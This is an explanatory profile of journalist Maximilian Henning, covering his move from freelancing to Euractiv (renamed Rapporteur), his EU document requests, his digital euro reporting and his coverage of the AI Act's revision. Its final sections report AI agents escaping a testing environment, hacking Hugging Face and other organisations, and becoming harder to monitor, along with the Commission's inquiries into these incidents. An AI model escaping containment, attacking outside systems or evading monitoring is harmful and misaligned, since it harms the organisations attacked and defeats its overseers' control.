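# Maximilian Henning, technology reporter at Euractiv (now Rapporteur)

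## Who is Maximilian Henning, and what is his present job?

Maximilian Henning is a Brussels-based journalist who covers the European Union's digital policy, including the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. He writes for Rapporteur, a Brussels news outlet on EU politics and policy that was called Euractiv until late September 2026. He joined the outlet as a technology reporter in July 2025, after working as a freelancer. His byline appeared there in November 2026, but his exact title since the name change is unconfirmed.

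### The July 2025 announcement and his beat

On 2 July 2025, Henning wrote on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, that he would be working "as tech reporter" at Euractiv from then on. He named five fields: the digital single market (the EU's long-running effort to let online services and digital goods cross its internal borders freely), start-ups, AI, open source (software whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse) and cybersecurity. He ended the post with his new work address and an offer of coffee to anyone interested in those fields. The post is the best evidence for when he started, but he didn't specify whether he joined on a staff contract.

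By December 2025 the profile text on the same account listed four fields instead of five. It still described him as a tech reporter at Euractiv but no longer listed open source. The omission may not mean much, since profile lines are short and Henning went on covering the subject. In September 2025 he shared an article about a German state that was replacing Microsoft Office with open alternatives, and in October he shared another about the International Criminal Court making a similar switch.

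AI was one of five subjects listed, but it took up more of his time than that suggests. About half of the ten Euractiv articles he shared on the account between mid-September and early December 2025 were mainly about AI. Most of those covered the AI Act and the campaign to loosen it.

The best source for where Henning lives is an older one, *Maximilian Henning*, ZEVEDI's profile of him from a journalist's residency he held there in June and July 2024. ZEVEDI is a German research centre on responsible digitalisation. According to the profile, he had lived in Brussels since 2023 and followed the Parliament, the Council and the Commission up close. Euractiv also had its headquarters in Brussels, and he has kept reporting on the same institutions, so there is little reason to think he has moved.

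### The institutions and the law he covers

Much of Henning's work follows laws through three EU institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and oversees how governments and companies apply them. Each proposal goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate. Both can amend the proposal, and both must approve it. They usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that includes the Commission. The recent loosening of the AI Act followed these steps. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Parliament and Council reached a first deal on 7 May 2026, as Glismann and Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*.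 Parliament approved the changes on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, explains that the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the top are nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, added by the omnibus, applies from December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal but subject to strict duties because their use can affect health, safety or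 fundamental rights. The Commission considers that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. The law also requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce the risks their models could create. The Commission can demand information from these developers, evaluate their models and, as a last resort, fine them up to 3% of annual turnover, as Henning explained in August 2026 in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

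### Euractiv before the change of name

Henning joined Euractiv, one of the older specialist newsrooms in Brussels, which dated from 1999 and was in the middle of a rebuild by 2025. Eddy Wax, who edits its morning newsletter, recalled its history on the last day of the old name. Wax and Ionta write in *Pourquoi je dis au revoir à Euractiv* that the outlet had earned a reputation as an authoritative source in the Brussels policy world, but that many people thought it had lost some of its edge. Its garish colours had earned it the nickname "Yellow Submarine", and Wax suggested that its habit of going unnoticed had too.

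Mediahuis, an Antwerp newspaper group that also publishes *De Standaard* in Belgium, *NRC* in the Netherlands and the *Irish Independent*, bought Euractiv in May 2023. The new owners changed both the newsroom and how the company made money. By September 2026 Euractiv had 50 journalists and editors, by Wax and Ionta's count. Henning arrived two years into the new ownership.

Euractiv wrote for people who work on EU policy or try to influence it. In a company description online in late 2024, it listed politicians, policymakers, businesses, journalists and civil society groups among its readers, and promised them free policy news in 12 languages. The news did not stay free, and by August 2026 the menu on Euractiv's French site offered only four editions: English, French, German and Spanish. Most of the other languages probably disappeared with the national partner sites, which published under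 the Euractiv name by licence and which the Brussels company began to drop in 2025.

### From Euractiv to Rapporteur

René Moerland, Euractiv's chief executive, told staff about the change of name on Monday 28 September 2026, and the company unveiled the new name that evening at Bozar, an arts centre in Brussels. The relaunch followed on Tuesday, according to *Euractiv relaunches as 'Rapporteur' in Brussels* (Smith, 2026). In EU jargon, a rapporteur is the member of the European Parliament who steers a particular law through the chamber. Euractiv had already used the name for its morning politics newsletter since 2025, so a reference to "Rapporteur" from before late September 2026 usually means the newsletter.

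Moerland gave Smith two reasons for the change. The new name marked the organisation's commitment to journalism, and the company saw an advantage over its rivals in having a European parent with reach across the continent. Its main rival is Politico Europe, which entered the Brussels market in 2015 in partnership with the German publisher Axel Springer. A week before the relaunch, Emmanuel Naert, Euractiv's head of product, had made the case to other publishers at a conference in Madrid. INMA, the trade association that organised the conference, summarises his argument in *Why Euractiv is giving up a 25-year-old name*: the newsroom, business model and technology had all changed since the takeover, and the old name no longer fitted.

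EUalive's *Euractiv becomes Rapporteur* more bluntly presents the new name as the latest step in a turn towards paying subscribers, and reports that Moerland also announced an end to EU-funded projects as a source of income. It adds that journalists from Politico and other outlets have replaced most of the old Euractiv staff, and that the new owners dropped the pro-European editorial mission of the founder, Christophe Leclercq. EUalive has an interest in the story because it was Euractiv's Bulgarian partner until the Brussels company ended the arrangement, and it now advertises itself as the free alternative. Wax and Ionta describe the rebuilt title as proudly European and fiercely independent, which is slightly at odds with the claim that the mission was dropped, although a newsroom can be proud of being European without campaigning for the EU. The turn towards subscribers is less disputable,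 since Henning's own story of August 2026 carried the label "Pro", apparently the mark of Euractiv's subscriber coverage.

The same shift ended the franchise network. EUalive lists six former partners that now publish under other names. The Slovak site became euBrief, the Czech one Update.eu, the Romanian one Espress.ro and the Bulgarian one EUalive itself, while the Polish and Italian sites took the name Focus Europe. The Brussels company now relies more on freelance correspondents in place of licensed partners.

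### What "Euractiv Germany" means in his case

EUalive does not list Germany and gives no new name for the German edition, which was part of Euractiv's own website, like the French and Spanish ones. The masthead of Euractiv's *Rapporteur* (2026) shows that the edition still appeared under the heading "Euractiv DE" on the day of the announcement in Brussels.

"Euractiv Germany" is thus best understood as this German-language edition. No known source shows that Henning held a post there or wrote for it. His July 2025 announcement and later profile texts mention Euractiv but no national desk.

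Euractiv's editions shared stories in translation, so a German text with Henning's name on it would not by itself show that he belonged to the German newsroom. The credit line would be better evidence. The French site ran his story of 26 August 2026 under his name but credited it to the main Euractiv site. The German edition treated his colleagues' work the same way. For example, it credited Wax's *Der Geist von König Leopold spukt bei einer Sitzung der EU-Kommission herum*, about a Commission meeting near Brussels, to the main site, but credited its own newsletter to the German edition. It may well have run translations of Henning's stories too, but no example has been found.

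The confusion is understandable, because Henning posts in German as well as English, has a Mastodon account on a server named after the city of Darmstadt, and as a freelancer wrote regularly for two German publications, the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org and the policy briefing *Tagesspiegel Background*. His work for Euractiv also includes some German politics. In December 2025, for instance, he reported on the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who was leading the push among EU governments for simpler tech rules. But that story was about a meeting of national governments at EU level, which is ordinary work for a Brussels correspondent.

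### His role at the end of 2026

The most recent source for Henning's job title predates Euractiv's change of name to Rapporteur. On 7 June 2026, his profile on AsktheEU, a website where anyone can request documents from EU bodies, described him as "Tech reporter at Euractiv". Such descriptions can stay online long after they stop being true, so the profile would be weak evidence on its own. However, the byline of 26 August shows that he was still covering AI for Euractiv that summer. For that story, he interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology.

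The only evidence for the period after September is one credit in a fortnightly newsletter on the AI Act, which Risto Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, on 24 November 2026, Uuk (2026) summarised an article by "Maximilian Henning from Rapporteur" about the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. Uuk linked to the article on Rapporteur's own website, so Henning was publishing there after the relaunch, and the credit is not just his old affiliation under a new name. He had already covered the same subject for Euractiv in August.

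Uuk gave no job title, however, and no Rapporteur author page or December byline for Henning has been found. The outlet was publishing as usual that month, and its morning newsletter of 3 December, Wax's *Von der Leyen builds spy watchtower*, went out under the new name. A gap of less than two weeks in one reporter's bylines means very little, and nothing suggests that Henning has left. He may well still be the outlet's tech reporter, since the November article fits the beat he announced in 2025. Until Rapporteur or Henning confirms his title, "journalist at Rapporteur" is the safer description.

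## What did he do before he joined Euractiv?

Before July 2025, Henning was a freelance journalist who wrote about digital policy, mostly for German outlets. He opened an account on AsktheEU in 2020 and used it to send questions to EU institutions before he moved to Brussels in 2023. His public profiles don't include his education or first jobs.

### The outlets he wrote for

An author page at the European Data Journalism Network, a group of newsrooms that use data to cover European affairs, has the fullest list of the outlets Henning freelanced for. His two regular clients were netzpolitik.org and *Tagesspiegel Background*. Netzpolitik.org is funded almost entirely by readers' donations and openly advocates for digital freedoms. *Tagesspiegel Background* is a subscription briefing from the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* for people who work in or around politics, and its readership is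 closer to Euractiv's than netzpolitik.org's is.

He also had bylines at EUobserver, a non-profit news site on EU affairs founded in 2000 that depends on its members' support, and at iafrikan.com, a site about technology in Africa. He did data journalism for SWR, the public broadcaster for south-western Germany. The author page has no date, so it's unclear which of these jobs came first or how long each lasted. He kept up the data work as a sideline and, according to his author note at netzpolitik.org, posts analyses on his own website when they turn up something interesting.

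### His access-to-documents requests

Regulation 1049/2001 lets people request documents from EU institutions. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. If it refuses, the requester can file a "confirmatory application", an appeal that obliges it to reconsider. AsktheEU publishes the correspondence, so Henning's requests are public even when no article followed.

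His AsktheEU profile, *Maximilian Henning*, listed about 145 requests in June 2026. The 20 requests on the last page have final messages dated between April 2021 and April 2022.

| Subject | Requests | Outcomes as marked on AsktheEU |
|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering rules | 7 | 4 refused, 1 awaiting internal review, 1 not held, 1 withdrawn |
| Private military and security companies | 4 | 2 refused, 1 successful, 1 not held |
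| World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on e-commerce | 2 | 1 partly successful, 1 referred elsewhere |
| EU training in Somalia on boarding merchant ships | 2 | 1 successful, 1 referred elsewhere |
| Other (platform work, company law, a security tender, fighter jets for Ukraine, the passport maker Semlex) | 5 | 2 refused, 1 successful, 1 not held, 1 answered by post |

The site marks eight of his requests as refused, three as successful and one as partly successful. These totals make his record look worse than it was, because four of the refusals came on the same day, 25 February 2022, and answered essentially the same question about how Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Lithuania had written the EU's money-laundering directives into national law. The request marked "handled by postal mail" also produced documents. Henning had asked for the Commission's correspondence with outside groups about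 its platform work directive, which covers people who find work through apps, and officials sent the reply by post because it had so many annexes.

Some requests failed because the institution didn't have the document. In *Blacklist of Private Military & Security Companies*, Henning asked the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, for a list of security firms that had fallen short of EU standards. A United Nations working group on mercenaries had mentioned such a list in 2018. The service replied on 8 February 2022 that it had no such list, and Henning asked the Commission for it the same day. The Commission missed its 1 March deadline to answer, and he complained the next day.

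He had less success with contracts. The diplomatic service refused to release its papers on two security companies, GardaWorld in Afghanistan and Page Protective Services in Palestine, and upheld both refusals on appeal. Henning had argued in *Contract & other documents for Page Protective Services in Palestine* that the public interest should override any grounds for secrecy, because private security had been under public scrutiny for twenty years and people couldn't debate the contracts without seeing them.

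A slightly later request, *WTO e-commerce July negotiation round* (2022), best shows how he argued with officials. In August 2022 Henning asked the Commission's trade department for its "flash report", a short account of the July round of talks, and for documents on the small-group negotiations about privacy. The department refused. It said the papers contained the EU's negotiating positions and unpublished positions of other WTO members, so releasing them would harm international relations.

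Henning appealed in November on two grounds. First, he wrote that he had already received flash reports from earlier rounds, so the Commission should check whether anything in this one made it more sensitive. He cited a 2011 ruling by the EU's General Court that the risk of harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. Second, he argued for partial release. The department had said that the parts it could disclose would be of no use to him, but the regulation requires institutions to release whatever an exception doesn't cover, whether or not it is useful.

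The Commission should have decided within 30 working days. It took 16 months and adopted its decision on 18 March 2024, more than a year and a half after the July round. AsktheEU marks the request as successful, which suggests that he got at least some of what he asked for.

No published article has been found that draws on any of the 20 requests in the table, so they're better evidence of his interests than of his published work. The same technique did lead to a published story in July 2024, when he was working on the digital euro.

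### The digital euro series

Henning spent June and July 2024 as a journalist in residence at ZEVEDI, which helped fund his research on the digital euro. This is a planned electronic form of central bank money that people could spend in shops and online, as a public alternative to private payment services. According to ZEVEDI's profile *Maximilian Henning*, he set out to learn what the EU, the European Central Bank (ECB), the member states, the banks and the payment companies each wanted from the project. He published four articles on it at netzpolitik.org between 2 and 17 July.

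The first two were introductions in German, with titles that translate roughly as "Who knows everything when you pay online" and "Digital euro: what's in it for me?". Henning reused the second title for a talk in Hamburg on 19 September 2024 at TINCON, a digital culture conference for young people. ZEVEDI's announcement of the talk, *Digitaler Euro* (2024), explains that cards and services such as Apple Pay are convenient, but the companies behind them can learn a lot about their customers, and US firms are very strong in the market. A digital euro should involve much less monitoring, though people might reasonably wonder what the EU would learn about their shopping and whether cash would survive.

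The third article, *EU Council discusses Digital Euro*, covered the member states' positions. It drew on Council working papers obtained through a freedom of information request, which netzpolitik.org published alongside the article. Henning found broad but limited support for privacy. Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands supported protecting users, but still wanted data collected and, where necessary, handed to the authorities to fight crimes such as fraud and tax evasion. The Commission's proposal went further than the rules for ordinary bank transfers by having the ECB and payment providers monitor online transactions in real time. The Dutch government asked whether the benefit was worth the cost and the loss of privacy.

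Offline payments divided the governments most. The Commission wanted to treat them much like cash. Payment providers would record when someone moved money into or out of an offline wallet, how much, and which device and account were involved, but nobody would monitor the payments themselves. Lithuania wanted to delete this exemption from monitoring, objecting that untraceable cash already sustained the shadow economy. Portugal had similar worries about money laundering. France wanted to extend the exemption. In May 2024 it proposed basing it on distance, so that a payment at a shop till would not be monitored even if it went through online, but a purchase from a web shop would be. France reasoned that people care about the situation they're paying in and little about the technical route.

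Another dispute concerned the "single access point", a central store of user identifiers at the ECB that would let people move their accounts between providers. Germany called it a possible "significant risk to privacy" and asked why the identifiers had to be in one place. Belgium, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2024, suggested reducing the risk with a law that would forbid central banks to identify users and require the banks to design the system so that they couldn't do so directly. Henning's account is easy to check against the published papers, which record negotiating positions that governments could still change.

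In the fourth article, *Standstill in EU Parliament*, Henning turned to the Parliament and was more critical. It had failed to agree a position before the June 2024 elections, and he put much of the blame on the conservative European People's Party. His main evidence was a letter to the chair of the economic affairs committee, in which three negotiators from other political groups, Paul Tang, Gilles Boyer and Henrike Hahn, complained about Stefan Berger, the German conservative who was steering the law through Parliament.

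The letter is fairly specific. Berger told the press in November 2023 that he wanted to split the digital euro from a companion law on cash, although the negotiators had agreed to keep them together. He missed a January deadline for his digital euro draft and delivered it in February, after repeated requests. The three wrote that he called no more meetings from late February. When Henning asked about the allegations, Berger didn't respond to them and referred him to answers he had given Politico. The three were political rivals, so their judgement of Berger's motives deserves some caution, but the missed deadline and the lack of meetings are harder to dispute.

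Henning also looked at Markus Ferber, who coordinated the conservatives' work on the committee. Ferber had declared 20,000 euros a year for sitting on an advisory board of Deutsche Vermögensberatung, a financial advice company, and smaller payments from savings and cooperative banks. Banks had reason to dislike the project because they feared that customers would move savings into digital euros, and several large ones were building their own payment service, Wero. Ferber denied any conflict of interest and told Henning that the proposal offered ordinary customers no added value. He wanted a version designed more for companies. The article shows that Ferber had financial ties to banks and shared some of their objections, but not that those ties caused the delay, and a conservative politician could hold the same views without them.

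Later reporting supports the main claim about delay. *Digital Euro*, from the German technology news site heise online, also describes Berger and other conservatives as slowing the law down. According to Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank (2026), the Parliament did not adopt its position until early July 2026, and only then could the trilogue begin. One open question was how many digital euros a person may hold. Two years earlier, Henning had described this as a dispute over limits between 500 and 3,000 euros.

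### Brussels journalism, the Eurostack and open source in 2025

On 31 January 2025, during his last months as a freelancer, Henning wrote on Mastodon that Brussels had "tons of stories" that mattered, especially on digital policy, and that too few people were looking at them. "We need more journalists here," he added. He argued that the EU, unlike national capitals, still had a bit of power left. The remark about national capitals was probably half a joke, but his complaint about the shortage of reporters seems sincere. His posts that month covered subjects such as the Commission's long list of upcoming digital projects and an audit of geoblocking, the practice of restricting online offers by a customer's location.

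In February he started a tracker on his website for articles that declared something a "wake-up call for Europe". He introduced it as "apropos nothing in particular", credited the idea to Jörg Lau, a German journalist, and asked for more examples, especially in languages other than English. The tone suggests he was poking fun at a phrase commentators had overused. He wondered in the same post how long he could keep the tracker going.

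He was more patient with the "Eurostack", a proposal for Europe to build up its own supply of digital technology, from chips and cloud computing to software. On 11 February he introduced it as a new attempt to fix problems that everyone had already diagnosed and that countless earlier initiatives had mostly failed to solve. In March he covered one of the policy questions behind it, whether public authorities should have to buy some of their digital services from European companies. He reported that a Commission spokesperson, asked (perhaps by him) about its plans for software and cloud purchases, said it was too early in the review to comment.

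In March, when many people were calling on the EU to support alternatives to US social networks, Henning pointed out that it had been doing so for some time. EU funding had helped pay for Mastodon, the video platform PeerTube and ActivityPub, the technical standard that lets such services exchange posts. By June that funding was in doubt. Plans to change the EU's flagship programme for funding open source had stayed vague for months, and on 19 June he drew attention to an internal document about them that netzpolitik.org was publishing. The programme was to continue under a new name and focus more on commercial value, and the document urged the Commission to support open source in public administrations. Many details were still missing when Henning moved to Euractiv two weeks later.

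## What has he reported on AI and digital policy since 2025?

Henning has covered the revision of the AI Act for longer than any other AI story. He began in September 2025, while the Commission was still deciding what to propose, and was still reporting on it in spring 2026, when the final negotiations nearly failed. He has also covered a dispute over how fast AI is progressing, the EU's response to AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Europe's efforts to rely less on American software.

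### The AI Act's revision, September to December 2025

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for them were late. Standards turn a law's general requirements into specifications a company can build to and test against. Without them, a manufacturer would struggle to know whether its product complied. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, sent the other governments a discussion note about the problem.

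Henning wrote about this note on 22 September, the day before the governments discussed it, using a leaked copy that Euractiv had obtained. He reported that the Danes wanted to hear which parts of the AI Act each country would like to "simplify", so the discussion could go well beyond the late standards. Euractiv labelled the story an exclusive, but Bertuzzi (2025) had described the note six days earlier in *EU countries asked for input on AI Act’s delays, simplification* for MLex, a news service on regulation. According to Bertuzzi, the Danes also asked how to deal with the delay and what extra support companies needed, especially smaller ones. Agence Europe, which also obtained the note, reported in *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* that one question was whether the late standards could justify a "pause" in the law.

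His next story, on 6 November, was also based on a leak, a draft of the digital omnibus that he had obtained. He reported that the Commission was considering more centralised oversight of AI, but that there was "no word yet" on a delay for high-risk systems. Other journalists had the draft too. Agence Europe's *With its ‘Digital Omnibus’, Commission wants to reopen GDPR* describes a version from 31 October and confirms the plan to centralise. *EU’s ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ points to pragmatic fixes* (2025), by the law firm CMS, identifies some smaller concessions in the leaked text, including an extra year for companies with generative AI already on the market to add machine-readable watermarks to its output.

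Henning's wording on the delay proved wise. Four days after his story, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported in its headline that there would be no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. This was true of the draft, but the Commission proposed a delay nine days later.

Henning's story of 19 November reported an officially announced delay to the high-risk rules. They would start to apply once standards and other support tools were ready, and at most 16 months later than planned, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explained. The Commission presented the whole package as technical amendments. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) states that its aim is to make compliance cheaper while keeping the laws' objectives. Critics in the European Parliament and civil society thought it dismantled protections. Henning told his followers to expect months of further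 debate in the Council "and especially in Parliament". The debate took seven months, and much of the trouble did arise in Parliament.

Some governments wanted to go further than the Commission. On 5 December Henning reported that Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, had acted as "lead hawk" for more simplification of the EU's tech rules that day. The story came from a meeting of ministers in the Council, and Henning mentioned no leaked document. Wildberger's general position was already public. At a summit in Berlin shortly before the omnibus came out, he had said he hoped it would be a "big bold step in the right direction", according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. Henning added that Germany kept pushing after it had seen the proposal, and that some countries backed Wildberger while others urged caution.

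### Merz, the Social Democrats and industrial AI

By March 2026 the delay was no longer the main difficulty. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and the two responsible committees in Parliament adopted theirs on 18 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Both wanted a fixed date instead of the Commission's flexible one. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education, employment or law enforcement, they chose 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

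They disagreed about AI inside industrial products. The AI Act is a "horizontal" law, meaning one set of rules covers AI in every sector. Machinery and medical devices also have their own EU safety laws. The centre-right in Parliament, with Germany's support, wanted the makers of such products to follow those sectoral laws instead of the AI Act. Pressure for this had been building since the winter. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* describes three political groups that wanted looser rules and together came close to a majority in Parliament. The centre-left and several governments opposed the change.

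The trilogue that was supposed to be the last ended after hours of talks without a deal, mainly because of industrial products. Henning then reported that Germany's governing parties had been divided on the issue. His article is available as a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a conservative, had made a final push to cut the rules for industrial AI, and his allies in the European People's Party pressed for the same cuts in the negotiations. His coalition partner, the Social Democrats, opposed him. The day before the trilogue, the party's group in the Bundestag, the German parliament, had sent its European colleagues a letter titled "VERY URGENT! Trilogue on AI Digital Omnibus".

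Merz made his case on competitiveness grounds, calling the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The reasoning is that a machine builder who already has to satisfy one safety law gains little from satisfying a second, and the paperwork takes time that foreign rivals can spend on their products. The argument also fit prevailing opinion in Brussels. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Lewis Silkin cites as background to the omnibus, attributed most of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to technology.

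The Social Democrats wanted their colleagues to oppose any weakening of the horizontal approach. They warned that the changes would bring significant risks, make the rules inconsistent and leave gaps in protection. They also argued that foreign companies would benefit more than European ones. If they were right, Merz's plan would harm the industry he wanted to help.

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain made a similar case in more technical terms in *Simplification Without Deregulation*. The AI Act has an annex that lists product safety laws in two sections. Products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while for those under Section B the requirements come mainly through the sectoral laws. The three countries objected to moving laws from A to B. They agreed that companies faced unnecessary burdens and that the AI Act could fit better with sectoral laws, but they thought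 the move would break up the common framework, reduce protection and create the legal uncertainty that its supporters wanted to remove.

The letter shows that Merz was not speaking for his whole coalition when he pressed for the cuts. Henning's story doesn't establish that the letter caused the talks to fail. The centre-left in Parliament and several governments already opposed the change, so the talks might well have failed anyway.

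### The law of June 2026

The negotiators had little time left because, without a deal, the original high-risk rules would have applied from August. They met again on 6 May and struck a deal overnight. The member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. After Parliament voted in June, the Council gave its final approval on the 29th, as EUbusiness reported that day.

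The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, the date both Parliament and the Council had asked for. That is 16 months after the old date, the longest delay the Commission had proposed. The new ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images takes effect a year before the high-risk rules.

Merz's side seems to have won part of the argument over industry. The Commission's proposal amended the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety regulation. The final version, in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also amends Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery. It does not amend the EU's law on medical devices, which suggests that the exemption is narrower than the centre-right had wanted. The argument may return, because policymakers expected broader changes for industry to come up again in the Commission's "Digital Fitness Check", a review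 of how the EU's tech laws work together.

### The scientists' letter to von der Leyen

On 10 November 2025, between his two omnibus stories, Henning reported on an open letter asking Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, to retract a forecast from a speech she gave in May. She had said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added, according to *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, an online post about the letter.

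Seventy-three scientists from Europe and North America had signed the letter by that Monday, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They objected mainly to the evidence behind the forecast. After what they called a lengthy process, the Commission had disclosed that the forecast relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI. In the letter, which appears in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the scientists dismissed these statements as marketing. They asked von der Leyen to seek impartial scientific evidence in future and to examine companies' claims more carefully.

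They were also worried about policy. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which published the letter, warned that the Commission could waste public money and propose harmful policies if it promoted AI hype during a "dangerous bubble". A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the letter had more than 200 signatories.

The Commission played down the forecast but did not retract it. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. The spokesperson said it was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

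The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which is vaguer than saying it would reach human level. Henning's article blurred this difference a little. Its opening, as excerpted by saubeidl in *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, described her as suggesting that AI would soon reach "parity with human intelligence", although the line under the headline kept her weaker wording. The scientists' objection to her sources doesn't depend on this distinction or on whether the forecast came true. By November 2026, the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, according to an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised that month.

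### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of the best-known incidents happened in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the time, the Commission was setting up a team to enforce the AI Act's rules for powerful models, and its powers took effect in August.

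Henning's Euractiv story of 26 August covered the first use of those powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told him in an interview that the Commission had that week demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models, but she wouldn't name them. Some companies received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. She wanted to know how developers kept people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

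More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright. The law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train their models on, and many had published little or nothing. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. Borak (2026), who covered the requests for MLex the same day, gave the figure of 30 for safety, security and training questions together. Henning's report is more precise because it shows that only some developers had to answer the safety questions.

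By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems, according to a German agency report, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, the same subjects she had listed to Henning in August.

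In November Henning reported in Rapporteur, this time citing a Commission spokesperson, that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. The new questions were much more closely tied to the incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. A developer that can't follow what its model is doing may not notice another break-in.

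The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations, which can end in fines, could begin that month. So far, the Commission has asked questions but has not found that either company broke the law.

### Digital sovereignty and other stories

Henning has also kept up his interest in open-source software, now mostly as part of the debate on digital sovereignty, the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. In September 2025 he wrote about a German state that was dropping Microsoft Office, and he recommended the article to anyone tired of "years-long debates" about the subject, because the state was actually making the switch. On 30 October, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would also replace Microsoft Office, with a European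 open-source package called Open Desk.

Larger projects were at an earlier stage. On 29 October the Commission allowed France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands to build shared digital infrastructure for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and, "curiously", as Henning put it, social networks. A month later he covered a group of lawmakers who wanted the European Parliament to use more European software and hardware.

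He has also covered video games and employment law. In July 2025 he reported that the Commission was apparently preparing a non-binding response to Stop Killing Games, a citizens' initiative to make developers keep their video games playable. That December, he wrote that an employment law planned for 2026 might cover AI systems that manage workers. The Commission had announced this itself but had not yet settled the details.

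### His own views on AI

Henning hasn't stated a view on AI risk, or on how strictly the EU should regulate AI, in any known interview, panel or opinion piece. Few records of his public appearances are available, so he may have done so elsewhere. His posts from July to December 2025 mostly announce articles, and he takes no position on either question in them.

Some of them are easy to misread. His post about the scientists' letter opens with advice not to base predictions about AI on what tech bosses say, which looks like his own advice until he attributes it to the scientists at the end of the sentence. He also put "simplify" in quotation marks when he wrote about the Danish note. That could signal doubt, but "simplify" was also the official word for the exercise, so he may have been quoting it. His choice of stories is no better a guide to his views, because a technology reporter in Brussels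 would have had to cover the AI Act's revision whatever he thought of it.
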